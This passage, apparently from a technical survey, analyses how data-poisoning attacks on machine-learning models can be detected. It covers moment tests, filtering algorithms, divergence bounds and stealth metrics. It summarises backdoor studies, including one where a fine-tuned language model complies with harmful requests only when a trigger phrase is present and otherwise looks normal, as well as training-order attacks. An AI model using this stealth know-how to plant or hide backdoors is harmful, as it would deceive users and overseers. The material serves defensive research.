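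Its predictions explained 58% of the variation in how a model's answers changed after training. A related test explained 90%. It starts from concepts in the answers and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward them. It also showed that a widely used public dataset rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model trained on it did become less safe. Bhalla and colleagues found this without a clean reference, but they could not have told from the statistics alone whether somebody had planted the pattern.

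Another approach is to remove unwanted effects without identifying them. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) starts with several datasets collected independently for the same task. The researchers fine-tune one model on each, use the agreement among the models to write new training answers, and train a fresh model on those answers. In their experiments, this suppressed planted and subliminal behaviour while keeping the intended skill. The method needs no list of features, but if the same poison has reached most of the datasets, the models will agree on its effects too.

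## Which orders matter to the model being trained

A defender who wants to protect one model can ignore changes in the data that would not affect what the model learns. Checking for every possible change is infeasible anyway because, as Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, comparing full joint distributions takes a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of features, even in simple cases. The highest order of statistics the defender must check depends on the model.

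### Moments and simple models

A moment is the average, over all records, of a product of features, and its degree is the number of factors. The average of x₁x₂ has degree 2. The average of x₁²x₂ has degree 3, although it involves only two features. If yes-or-no features are coded as +1 and −1, every square equals 1, so repeated factors drop out and degree is the same as order. Two datasets then have the same moments up to degree k exactly when they have the same table for every set of k features.

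Some models depend on only a few moments. Least-squares regression picks the polynomial p that minimises the average of (y − p(x))², where y is the label and x the other features. Multiplying out gives

average of y² − 2 × average of y·p(x) + average of p(x)².

If p has degree k, this expression contains moments of the features up to degree 2k, and joint moments of the label with up to k features. When all of these moments match those of the clean data, the fitted polynomial is the same, whatever the attacker changed at higher orders.

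In the earlier example of 800 invented patients, the data falsely show that a treatment helps women and harms men. A linear regression of recovery on sex and treatment uses only the pairwise tables, which the attacker did not change, so it predicts a 50% chance of recovery for everyone, before and after the attack. A decision tree that splits by sex and then by treatment predicts 75% for treated women and 25% for treated men. Checking pairs therefore protects the linear model completely but gives the tree no protection. A typical tree-building program that makes at most t splits along any path uses counts of up to t features together with the label, so a defender would have to check order t + 1.

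### A test that protects a class of functions

Most models are not low-degree polynomials, but such polynomials approximate many of them. Testable learning builds on this with an algorithm that first tests the data and may reject them. It must accept data that come from the reference distribution. Whenever it accepts, its error is provably close to the best possible for a stated class of functions.

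Klivans and colleagues extended this to classifiers whose inputs may differ after training. The learner has labelled training data from a reference distribution and unlabelled test inputs from any distribution. For d features (M in the earlier sections), a target error of ε and a chosen degree k, their moment-matching test runs as follows.

1. Compute every moment of the test inputs up to degree 2k.
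2. Reject the test inputs if any moment differs from its reference value by more than Δ = ε / (100B²d⁴ᵏ), where B is a limit on the size of the polynomials' coefficients.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree at most k to the labelled training data by least squares.
4. Classify each input by the sign of that polynomial.

The tolerance Δ in step 2 is chosen so that two polynomials that nearly agree on the training data also nearly agree on the test inputs. If both polynomials have degree k and coefficients no larger than B, their squared difference has degree 2k and at most d²ᵏ terms, each with a coefficient of at most B²d²ᵏ. If every moment of the test inputs is within Δ of the corresponding training moment, the average squared difference changes by at most B²d⁴ᵏΔ, which is ε/100.

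The proof also needs two polynomials that sandwich the true function f, one below it and one above it at every input. The average squared gap between them is at most ε/100 under the reference distribution. Because the squared gap is a polynomial, its average stays small on the test inputs, and f stays close to the lower polynomial there. The fitted polynomial is close to the lower one on the training data and stays close to it on the test inputs, so it is also close to f there. An ordinary approximation would not be enough, because it could be accurate on average but badly wrong in the region where the test inputs have moved.

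The degree depends on the functions the learner might need. These values, which omit constants and smaller factors, suffice when the features are independent and each takes one of two values with equal probability. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

| True function | Degree k |
|---|---|
| Decision tree of size s | log(s/ε) |
| One linear classifier | 1/ε² |
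| All of ℓ linear classifiers must agree | ℓ⁶/ε² |

*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced the last of these for normally distributed features. At an error of 0.1, the dependence on ℓ fell from ℓ⁶ to about ℓ³, or from 729 to 27 for three classifiers. For arbitrary combinations of ℓ linear classifiers, it fell from exponential to about ℓ⁵. These are upper limits, so lower degrees might be enough, but they are far above the degree of 2 that a check of pairs covers.

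Running time grows as d to a power proportional to k, and the tolerance shrinks just as fast. With d = 40 features, k = 1, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the test allows a moment to differ by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and estimating an average of +1s and −1s that precisely would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ records. The bounds in the proof are crude, and a finer analysis could loosen them a lot. For now, the theorem shows which orders matter but does not give a defender usable thresholds.

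For some classes of functions, no test of this kind can work with a practical number of examples. One such class is the monotone functions, which never change from yes to no when a record gains a feature. Klivans and colleagues prove that a learner with the same guarantee for all monotone functions needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples once d, the number of features, is large. With 1,000 features, that would be about a trillion examples.

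For other models, a defender who knows what the model has learned can check much less than moment matching requires. For a single linear classifier, matching moments requires computation that grows as d to a power of about 1/ε². Ignoring constants, that exponent is 100 at an error of 0.1. A method that uses the classifier itself reduces the exponent to about log(1/ε), or 2.3. It estimates the classifier so precisely from the training data that only inputs very near the boundary remain in doubt, then counts how many test inputs lie there. If nearly all training examples have the same label, the boundary is too far out to estimate, so the method checks moments of degree log(1/ε) to make sure that few test inputs lie that far out.

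This test checks for shifted inputs but does not check the training labels. It guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε, where λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any one function in the class achieves. Suppose an attacker swaps a tenth of the labels between handwritten 4s and 9s. The pictures are unchanged, so their moments match and the test accepts. But λ is now at least 0.1, so the error bound is at least 320%, which guarantees nothing. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, since no check of inputs can reveal that every label has been reversed. To defend against poisoned training data, the defender has to include the label in the moments, as in the regression example.

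### From rejecting data to filtering it

The moment test is brittle even for shifted inputs. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out that it can reject a distribution that differs from the reference in only ε/d^O(k) of its probability, where O(k) means some constant times k. This is partly because the test's tolerance is so small. Extreme values in numerical features add to the problem. For example, the fourth moment of a standard normal feature is 3, but a single value of 20 among 10,000 records raises it to 19. Unpoisoned data also contain typing errors and readings from faulty sensors, so a defender who used this test would reject almost every dataset.

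Goel and colleagues replace the comparison with a one-sided limit. For every polynomial p of degree k, the average of p² in the suspect data may not exceed its reference value by more than a chosen factor. Lower values are harmless because the proof only requires the gap between the sandwiching polynomials to stay small. If some p exceeds the limit, almost all records with p² above some threshold are outliers. The algorithm deletes those records and looks for another polynomial that exceeds the limit. This resembles spectral signatures, which also search for a direction of unusually high variance, but it covers products of features and uses a clean reference.

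Associative poisoning could easily stay within this limit. If two independent features each occur in half of the records, the strongest possible attack raises two cells of their 2×2 table from 0.25 to 0.5 and empties the other two. If the records within each cell are otherwise typical, then for any polynomial p, the average of p² can at most double. The guarantee of Goel and colleagues permits an increase of more than 200-fold, so the algorithm can leave all the poison in place. That is acceptable when the aim is a low error rate, but not when the defender wants to protect the association itself.

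The same work also covers poisoned training data, where the attacker corrupts both inputs and labels. If the corrupted share is a small enough fraction of ε, the classifier's error is at most ε, whereas an earlier method guaranteed only √ε. For ε = 0.01, the bound is 1% instead of 10%.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*. Their attacker sees the entire clean dataset and replaces a share η of it with arbitrary labelled records, which is very close to how Mohus and colleagues poison photographs. The defender has a clean reference sample without labels. The algorithm considers all polynomials up to a chosen degree whose average absolute value is tiny on the reference sample. It first discards any suspect record on which one of these polynomials is enormous, then finds the polynomial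 with the largest total over the remaining suspect records. If that total is small, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it finds a threshold that the polynomial exceeds on at least R times as many suspect records as expected from the reference sample, deletes those records and repeats. Apart from a small allowance, at most one in R deleted records is clean.

The algorithm then fits a polynomial to the remaining records, this time minimising the absolute error. Without the filter, one record far from all others could ruin the fit, because any polynomial that isn't constant becomes huge somewhere. The filter prevents this by making the average of p² − 1 small in the suspect data, where p is a polynomial that approximates a function with values +1 and −1. This average is already close to zero in clean data. After filtering, few records with extreme values of p can remain, and each of the other poisoned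 records can do only limited damage.

The resulting classifier has an error of at most 2η + ε on clean data, and no method can improve on the factor of 2 in general. An attacker who replaces a tenth of the records can therefore cause an error of at most about 20%. For the strongest attack on high cheekbones and male, which replaces 58% of CelebA, the bound is above 100%. This guarantee requires only an ordinary approximation, not a sandwiching one, which lowers the required degree considerably.

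The bound also applies to the average over all records, but an attacker may care about only a few of them. Someone who replaces 1% of a hospital's records can cause an error of up to 2% overall. If 2% of patients take a certain drug, the model could be wrong about all of them without violating the guarantee.

Klivans and colleagues also consider an attacker who can add more records than the clean dataset contains but can't remove any. If half of the final dataset is fake, and the best function in the class misclassifies 5% of all records, the learner's error on clean data is at most 10% plus ε. This guarantee requires sandwiching polynomials. If the attacker gives the fake records labels that no function in the class can fit, the 5% rises, and so does the bound on the learner's error.

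Both versions depend on a large clean reference. The filter needs at least d²ᵏ/ε³ clean records, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 40 features and ε = 0.1, this is 1.6 million records at degree k = 1 and 2.6 billion at k = 2, while the defences described earlier assume between a few dozen and 10,000 clean examples. Running time is also an obstacle for functions that require several linear classifiers to agree, because the exponent of d is proportional to 1/ε⁸, which is 100 million at ε = 0.1.

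The newest filter uses the model's predictions to compute its moments. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, by Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), first trains a classifier, then averages polynomials separately over the records it labels "yes" and those it labels "no". It deletes test inputs that make either average much larger than in the training data. The method then needs only a weaker kind of sandwiching, in which the average gap must be small but the average squared gap need not be. For rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or ...", with s parts, the exponent of d falls from about √s to about (log s)². The method filters shifted test inputs and assumes that the training data are sound, but a defender against poisoned labels would also need to split the moments by label.

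### Contamination that matches many moments

An attacker can also choose contamination that filters based on low moments cannot detect. For example, if a clean feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 1, the attacker can replace a tenth of the records with values from a normal distribution with mean −0.9 and variance 0.1. The mean of the whole dataset is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and its variance is 1. A defender who estimates the mean from these data gets 0 instead of 0.1, and nothing in the first two moments suggests contamination. The third moment reveals it, because it is 0.17 and would be 0 for a normal distribution with mean 0.

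With one feature, 10,000 records are enough to see this. With 1,000 features, the attacker can apply the shift along a hidden direction that involves all of them equally. The third moment of any three features then changes by only about 0.000005, and a defender who tested triples one at a time would need more than a trillion records. Testing the triples together would take far fewer records, but a more elaborate attack can also match the third and fourth moments.

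*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) turns this into a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages of bounded functions, each with a small error. Apart from hashing, nearly every check in the preceding sections is of this type. If the data along the hidden direction match the first m moments of a normal distribution, such an algorithm needs either a number of averages exponential in some power of d, or averages so precise that the number of records required grows as d raised to a power proportional to m.

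When an attacker corrupts a share ε of normally distributed data, an algorithm with unlimited computing time can estimate the mean to within a constant times ε. The best fast algorithm has an error larger by a factor of about √log(1/ε), and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no fast statistical query algorithm can do substantially better. They also give a filter based on higher-order moments that reaches the best accuracy, with a running time that roughly matches the lower bound.

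An attacker doesn't even have to insert anything. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) consider an adversary who can only hide records, each with a probability of at most ε that may depend on its values. Two normal distributions whose means differ by a small amount δ have nearly the same density except far from the centre, so hiding a few records makes one look just like the other over a wide range. A small further adjustment near the centre cancels what is left in the low moments. The number of moments that this attacker can match grows roughly as

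(ln(1/(1 − ε)) / δ)².

For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the lower bound on the degree is about 125, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and halving δ quadruples it. An algorithm in the same paper nearly matches this bound, so high degrees are necessary for this kind of method and nearly sufficient.

These results apply to hidden directions. An attack on one pair of labelled features is much easier to find because a table of pair counts includes that pair. The lower bounds are more worrying for images and text, where the attacker may choose a combination of learned features that nobody has listed.

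Matching moments do not always make detection hard, either. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) constructs two distributions with identical low moments that a simple program can tell apart. In the reference distribution, every record is a random point from a normal distribution, multiplied by a random scale. In the other, a small share of the records lies on a single line through the origin. Two random points in a space with many dimensions almost never lie on the same line through the origin, so the program takes a modest sample and looks for two records that are multiples of each other. It still works if someone moves every point slightly.

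For exact matching, the proof reaches a degree of a constant times √(log n / log log n), where n is the number of features. The square root is only about 2.3 for a million features. A second construction places a share of the records at a single point and misleads low-degree methods up to far higher degrees, but the program only has to look for records at or near that point. Counting repeated photographs in the image experiment of Mohus and colleagues would compare records with each other, as the search for records on a line does. It could work however well their attack balanced the feature frequencies.

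### What neural networks learn from higher orders

Neural networks learn from more than means and pairwise associations, so checking statistics only up to order 2 may not be enough for a defender. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which Refinetti and colleagues removed the higher-order cumulants of each class from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The accuracy of various networks fell by up to 65 percentage points. A cumulant of three or more features is the part of their moment that lower orders don't explain. For normally distributed data, all cumulants above order 2 are zero.

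Székely and colleagues then measured how much data a network needs to learn from such cumulants alone. They generated two classes of inputs with the same means and covariances. One class was normally distributed. The other deviated from normality along one hidden direction, and the deviation first appeared in the fourth-order cumulants. The amount of data needed depends on the number of features d.

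| Method | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Unlimited computing | about d |
| Fast algorithms, by the best available evidence | about d² |
| Neural network | about d² |
| Random features (only the last layer learns) | more than d² |

With d² records, random features did no better than guessing. According to the table, a network needs around a million records for 1,000 features, ignoring constants. A change that no pairwise check can detect can therefore affect a neural network if the dataset is large enough. In a smaller dataset, the same change might have little effect on the model, so missing it would do the defender little harm.

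The experiment also suggests that a defender with a clean reference could train a network to separate clean records from suspect ones. The network in the experiment had the same task, which was to distinguish two sets of inputs whose pairwise statistics agree. The defender's network would need roughly as many records as a victim's network needs to pick up the hidden direction. This is an inference from synthetic data, and the defence requires a clean reference about as large as the suspect dataset.

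An image generator is harder to defend than a classifier because it is trained to reproduce the joint distribution. A changed association between features therefore damages it even if the change would not raise any classifier's error. The theorems about classifiers don't cover this damage, so a defender has to choose which order of statistics to check based on which associations must be right.

Many of the theorems also assume normally distributed features or independent fair coin flips, and CelebA's attributes are neither. The filter of Klivans and colleagues works for a broader family of distributions, in which no low-degree polynomial takes extreme values too often. A number A measures how far a distribution departs from this condition, and the reference sample has to grow at least as fast as the square of A. Rare features make A large. For a word that occurs in one text in a million,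 A is at least about 27,000, which multiplies the required reference sample by more than 700 million. Dropping rare words from the check would solve this problem, but an attacker can change the associations of rare features with the fewest edits.

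## Measuring the stealth of a poisoning attack

Mohus and colleagues also use order to measure stealth. They know of no standard measure, so they propose a "rudimentary" one that rates an attack by the lowest level of detector that would detect it. Elsewhere in the paper, they instead describe stealth as leaving the finished model's performance and the frequency of the targeted features unchanged. Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers call an attack stealthy if its poison is hard to detect, and others if it alters only a small share of the data. The same attack can therefore rate well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

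### Labels, single records and trained models

Fendley and colleagues divide stealth into several measures. The first is whether the poisoned records have correct labels. Most papers report this as yes or no, but Fendley and colleagues propose counting the poisoned records whose label matches the one a person would give. They call this count "human label disagreement", although their formula adds one for every agreement. The second measure, input stealthiness, is the average score of the poisoned inputs on a test of how natural they look, such as grammar or fluency. The third, model stealthiness, is the trained model's score on a test for signs of poisoning, such as a spectral signature.

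Correct labels and natural inputs help an attack get past a person or a filter that checks one record at a time, but they don't measure changes across the dataset. In the image experiment of Mohus and colleagues, every replacement was a real photograph with its own label, so the attack would score perfectly on both measures whether it changed the MCC by 0.01 or by 1. Swapping labels between handwritten 4s and 9s scores badly on label correctness, because anyone who looks at the altered pictures can see that their labels are wrong.

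*Pick your Poison* (2023) measures stealth by how well a detector separates equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, using the area under the ROC curve. It repeats this for different numbers of poisoned samples and plots the results as a curve. This is an advantage over Mohus and colleagues' levels, which don't depend on how much the attacker changed. But the plot describes trained models, and a defender who wants to stop the poison before training needs the same information about datasets.

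### Distance between clean and poisoned data

A more general definition comes from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives a definition that he first presented in 1998. Two prisoners exchange letters, and a warden reads each one and must decide whether it contains a hidden message. If p is the distribution of ordinary letters and q the distribution of letters with hidden messages, the security of the system depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence

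D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and Cachin then calls the system perfectly secure. Otherwise, the system is secure up to whatever limit the divergence stays below. For n independent letters, the total divergence is n times as large, so Cachin divides by n to get a figure per letter. (He uses logarithms to base 2, but natural ones keep the units the same as for MI.)

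This measure limits what any detector can do. If a detector raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a hidden message with probability β, then

α ln(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(p‖q).

For poisoning, p is the distribution of clean records and q that of poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker gives two independent features, each present in half of the records, an MCC of 0.1. The divergence is 0.005 per record, or 0.5 for 100 records. By the inequality, every detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% must miss the attack at least half the time, whatever order of statistics it uses. The best test for this pair would miss it about three quarters of the time. Cachin also uses the standard result that processing data cannot increase the divergence, so a table of pair counts can never contain more evidence than the records.

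The definition assumes that the defender knows the distribution of clean datasets. A defender with a small reference sample or an incomplete list of features will detect poisoning less well than the limit allows. If the defender has the exact original dataset, only that dataset counts as clean, so the divergence from any other is infinite.

Cachin warns that the result is only as good as the model of ordinary messages. A message encrypted with a one-time pad looks exactly like random bits, so it is perfectly secure under a model in which ordinary letters are random bits, but no real warden would let prisoners send such letters. Similarly, an attack can have a low divergence from a simplified model of clean data and still look strange to someone who knows the real data.

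*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), which deals with programs that classify internet traffic, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, to measure how close the poisoned records are to the class they imitate. It also trains an anomaly detector on a clean tenth of the training data and finds that the detector has difficulty separating poisoned records from clean ones. Both tests check whether the poisoned records stand out from the others, but they don't measure how much the whole dataset changed, which also depends on the share of records that are poisoned. When that share is small, the divergence of the whole dataset is roughly proportional to the square of that share.

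### The link between effect and detectability

For associative poisoning, the divergence has a simple relation to the attack's effect. Suppose all features are independent in the clean data, so that p(x) is the product of the marginals. The attacker associates two features, X and Y, and keeps every marginal. The divergence of the poisoned data from the clean data is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

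The features other than X and Y have the same distribution in q and p and are independent of everything else, so they cancel. In the remaining fraction, the denominator is the product of the clean marginals of X and Y. The attack preserved those marginals, so they are also the marginals of the poisoned data, and

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x, y) ln(q(x, y)/(q(x)q(y))).

This is the formula for mutual information (MI), so the divergence equals the MI that the attacker created. If the attacker creates associations among more than two features, the divergence includes associations of every order. In the XOR example, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.693, even though every pair of coins has an MI of zero.

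Here the poisoned distribution comes first, whereas Cachin puts the clean one first. The two versions differ little when the change is small, and both round to 0.0050 for the MCC of 0.1. When two features each occur in half of the records and their MI is 0.119, Cachin's version is 0.130.

The divergence is also the average evidence that each poisoned record gives a detector designed for this attack. With an MCC of 0.1, the two features agree (both present or both absent) in 55% of poisoned records, compared with 50% of clean ones. The detector can keep a running score by adding ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095 for each record where they agree and ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105 for each record where they don't. On poisoned data, the score rises by an average of 0.55 × 0.095 − 0.45 × 0.105 = 0.005 per record, which is the MI. On clean data, it falls by about the same amount.

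In clean data, the final score exceeds ln K with a probability of at most 1/K. A threshold of ln 20, or 3.0, therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the pair is unknown, the detector has to keep a score for each of m pairs, and the threshold rises to ln(20m), or 3.0 + ln m. The table gives the number of records at which the average score reaches the threshold. An MI of 0.119 is the average that Mohus and colleagues measured in pictures from Diffusion-GAN after linking "mouth slightly open" with "wearing lipstick".

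| Pairs to search | Threshold | Records at an MI of 0.005 | Records at an MI of 0.119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the pair is known) | 3.0 | 600 | 25 |
| 780 (40 features) | 9.7 | 1,900 | 81 |
| 499,500 (1,000 features) | 16.1 | 3,200 | 135 |
| 1.9 billion (about 61,500 features) | 24.4 | 4,900 | 205 |

When the defender does not know the pair, the number of records required grows surprisingly slowly with the number of candidate pairs. Going from one pair to 1.9 billion multiplies it by about eight. These figures are for the average score, and chance can push the actual score lower. To detect an MCC of 0.1 in 95% of cases with the Bonferroni thresholds, a defender needs about 1,300 records for a known pair, 3,200 for 780 pairs and 4,900 for 499,500 pairs.

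An attacker can reduce the evidence only by reducing the effect. Halving the MCC cuts the evidence per record to about a quarter, so the defender needs four times as many records. If a dataset grows a hundredfold, an attacker must cut the association to a tenth to stay equally well hidden.

The divergence equals the change in MI only if the clean features are independent. In the earlier CelebA example, they are already associated. An ε of 0.118 leaves MI at its clean value of 0.03, but the divergence between the clean and poisoned tables is about 0.12.

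### What performance on clean data can show

Many papers treat an attack as stealthy if the poisoned model still performs well on clean data. If a generative model learns the poisoned distribution exactly, its average loss on clean data exceeds that of a perfect clean model by the divergence D(p‖q) per record. For an MCC of 0.1, that is 0.005 per record. If each record is a text of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the loss per token rises by 0.000005, and perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by 0.0005%. This increase is too small to notice among the ordinary differences between training runs, although a few thousand training texts would be enough to detect the association directly.

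Performance on clean data is even less informative when the poison rate is low. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if a model's training objective varies smoothly with the poison rate, the loss on clean data generally rises with the square of that rate. Poisoning a tenth as much data then raises the loss by only a hundredth as much.

In Halder and colleagues' experiments with language models, perplexity instead rose as a non-integer power of the poison rate, and that power changed with model size and training time. To explain this, they analyse a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. If the chance of a value above t is t^(−r), the power is r/(r + 2) when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, and 2 − 2/r when records are plentiful. For r = 4, these are 0.67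 and 1.5, so reducing the poison rate tenfold would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 or 32. Performance on clean data can therefore be more sensitive to small amounts of poison than the square rule suggests. But they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and did not measure whether any backdoor worked, so their results don't show how visible a typical backdoor would be.

### A small change of low order

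Mohus and colleagues rank any change in a marginal as easier to detect than a change that appears only in pairs of features. This ranking is correct for a detector that has exact statistics of the original dataset, but often wrong for one that has to allow for sampling error.

In a dataset of 10,000 records where every feature should occur half of the time, one attacker could add a feature to 20 records and raise its frequency from 0.500 to 0.502. Another could leave every feature's frequency unchanged but correlate two previously independent features, giving them a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.3.

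| | Altered marginal | Altered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 |
| Shift in standard errors | 0.4 | 30 |
| Divergence per record | 0.000008 | 0.046 |
| Total evidence in 10,000 records | 0.08 | 457 |

The level 1 attack is nearly undetectable, but the level 2 attack is easy to detect by counting pairs. Each record in the level 2 attack contains almost 6,000 times as much evidence as a record in the level 1 attack. An attack's level can be used to identify which checks could detect it, but not to predict how well they will work.

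### A few hundred documents in a huge corpus

Backdoors in language models are a harder test because the poison can be a tiny part of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

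The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If stealth is measured by poison rate, the same documents are about 20 times stealthier in the largest model's training data only because it contains more clean text.

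Whether more text hides 250 poisoned documents depends on which feature a defender counts, even if the defender looks only at first-order changes. Suppose the corpus has 260 million documents. The count for a common word that should occur in half of them has a standard error of about 8,000 documents, so 250 extra occurrences are 0.03 standard errors. If the trigger should occur in ten documents and occurs in 260, the excess is 79 standard errors.

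If the trigger could never occur in clean data, one occurrence would prove tampering, and the divergence of the poisoned data from the clean data would be infinite. But every new web crawl contains product names, usernames and other strings that no earlier crawl contained. A defender who compares a new crawl with an older reference would find the trigger on a long list of new strings, nearly all harmless. Checking the surrounding text would shorten the list, because several hundred random tokens differ greatly from natural writing. Souly and colleagues did not test any filters, so it is unclear how many of their poisoned documents would pass one.

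Poisoning is much harder to detect in the trained model. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The model still refused nearly all such requests when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar-looking phrase, and it did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

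The effect of associative poisoning depends on the share of records the attacker alters, so creating the same association in a dataset ten times as large requires ten times as many edits. The defender also has ten times as much evidence, so an association of fixed strength becomes easier to detect as datasets grow. By contrast, a backdoor that uses a fixed number of documents can become harder to detect in common features.

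### Reordering the training data

An attack can also leave the dataset unchanged and alter only the order in which the model receives the records. Neural networks learn by adjusting after each small batch of records, a method that assumes every batch is a random sample. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) describes an attack that violates this assumption. The attacker trains a second, simpler model on the same batches and uses it to estimate how badly the victim's model predicts each record. The attacker then supplies the records in an order that makes learning difficult, such as from the best predicted to the worst.

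Changing only the order of whole batches reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 79%, but had almost no effect on accuracy for a collection of news articles. Moving single records between batches did far more damage. The best CIFAR-10 models then reached only 26% to 31% accuracy, and they did so in the first epoch (one pass through the data), while the attacker was still collecting records. In later epochs they did little better than guessing. Both attacks use every record once per epoch, so they preserve the number of records, the marginals, all joint distributions and the hash of every file.

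Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine records. For each batch, the attacker looks for clean records whose combined effect on the model resembles that of poisoned ones. The trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the victim's model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. Because the attacker chooses records to suit each batch, some may appear often and others never. A defender might notice this by counting how often each record appears in training.

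All these attacks require access to the software or hardware that delivers data during training, so they are outside the usual definition of data poisoning. But they show a limit of every measure based on the dataset, because the divergence between the clean and attacked datasets is zero and feature statistics of any order are identical.

A defender can find traces of attacks that reorder the training data by treating each record's position in the training sequence as a feature. Such an attack leaves the list of positions and the list of prediction errors unchanged but pairs them differently, so it is a marginal-preserving attack on those two features. With 50,000 records in random order, the correlation between position and error should be zero, with a standard error of 0.0045. Sorting the records by error would raise it to nearly the maximum. Another tested order alternates between the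 best and worst predicted records and works towards the middle. This would leave the correlation near zero, but a defender could see the spread of the errors shrink over time. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* assumes that clean data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the records is equally likely. These tests check that assumption, which Shumailov and colleagues note hardly anyone checks in practice.

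In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the targeted attacks they tested barely affect a model's overall performance. These attacks slightly alter 1% of the training images to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. Xu and colleagues write that targeted attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level", which is wrong if taken literally, because altered pixels change the joint distribution of pixels. Preserving overall performance is a much weaker kind of stealth than leaving the distribution unchanged.

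The table compares three of these attacks.

| Measure | Associative poisoning with genuine photographs | 250 documents with a trigger | Reordered batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest order that changes | 2 | 0 if the attacker adds documents, 1 if they replace others | None |
| Correct labels | Yes | No labels to check | Yes |
| Natural-looking records | Yes | No | Yes |
| Performance on clean inputs | Little change | Little change | Large drop on images, none on news |
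| Distance from clean data | Grows with the association | Large if the trigger is new | Zero unless the defender includes position |

### What a stealth report should state

A useful report on stealth lets defenders work out whether their own checks would catch the attack. To do that, it must give the lowest order of statistic in which the attack appears, the size of the shift, the number of records, the clean reference, the list of features, and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

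In one of the CelebA attacks, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the 121,599 training photographs links "high cheekbones" with "male" as strongly as possible. The change first appears at order 2, in the joint statistics of pairs of attributes, and moves the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the two attributes by 0.012. A defender who knows the exact clean probabilities and checks all pairs of the 40 labelled attributes will flag the altered pair about 55% of the time, with a 5% chance of any false alarm.

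The result can be completely different if one of these details differs. The next table gives the approximate chance of flagging the change, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% in every row.

| Check | Clean reference | Attacker controls 1% | Attacker controls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 marginals | Exact probabilities | None | None |
| All 780 pairs | Exact counts of the original dataset | 100% | 100% |
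| The altered pair only | Exact probabilities | 98% | Over 99% |
| All 780 pairs | Exact probabilities | 55% | Over 99% |
| All 780 pairs | 1,000 trusted records | Under 0.1% | 40% |

If the attacker had recoloured backgrounds instead, as in the earlier example with unlabelled properties, every entry would be "none". If a report gives the level of the attack but not the feature list, readers can't rule out this kind of attack.

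The false-alarm rate has to be fixed because averages over all rates can hide large differences between detectors. Suppose one detector identifies half of all poisoned datasets with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Another gives poisoned datasets slightly higher scores in general. Both can have an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detects about 50% of the attacks, but the second detects only about 9% if its scores follow a normal distribution.

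Averages can also hide wide variation between attacks. Xu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on pictures of planes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. They recommend judging attacks by the hardest targets. Detection rates may vary just as much between feature pairs, so a report should give the range over several pairs, including pairs of rare features.

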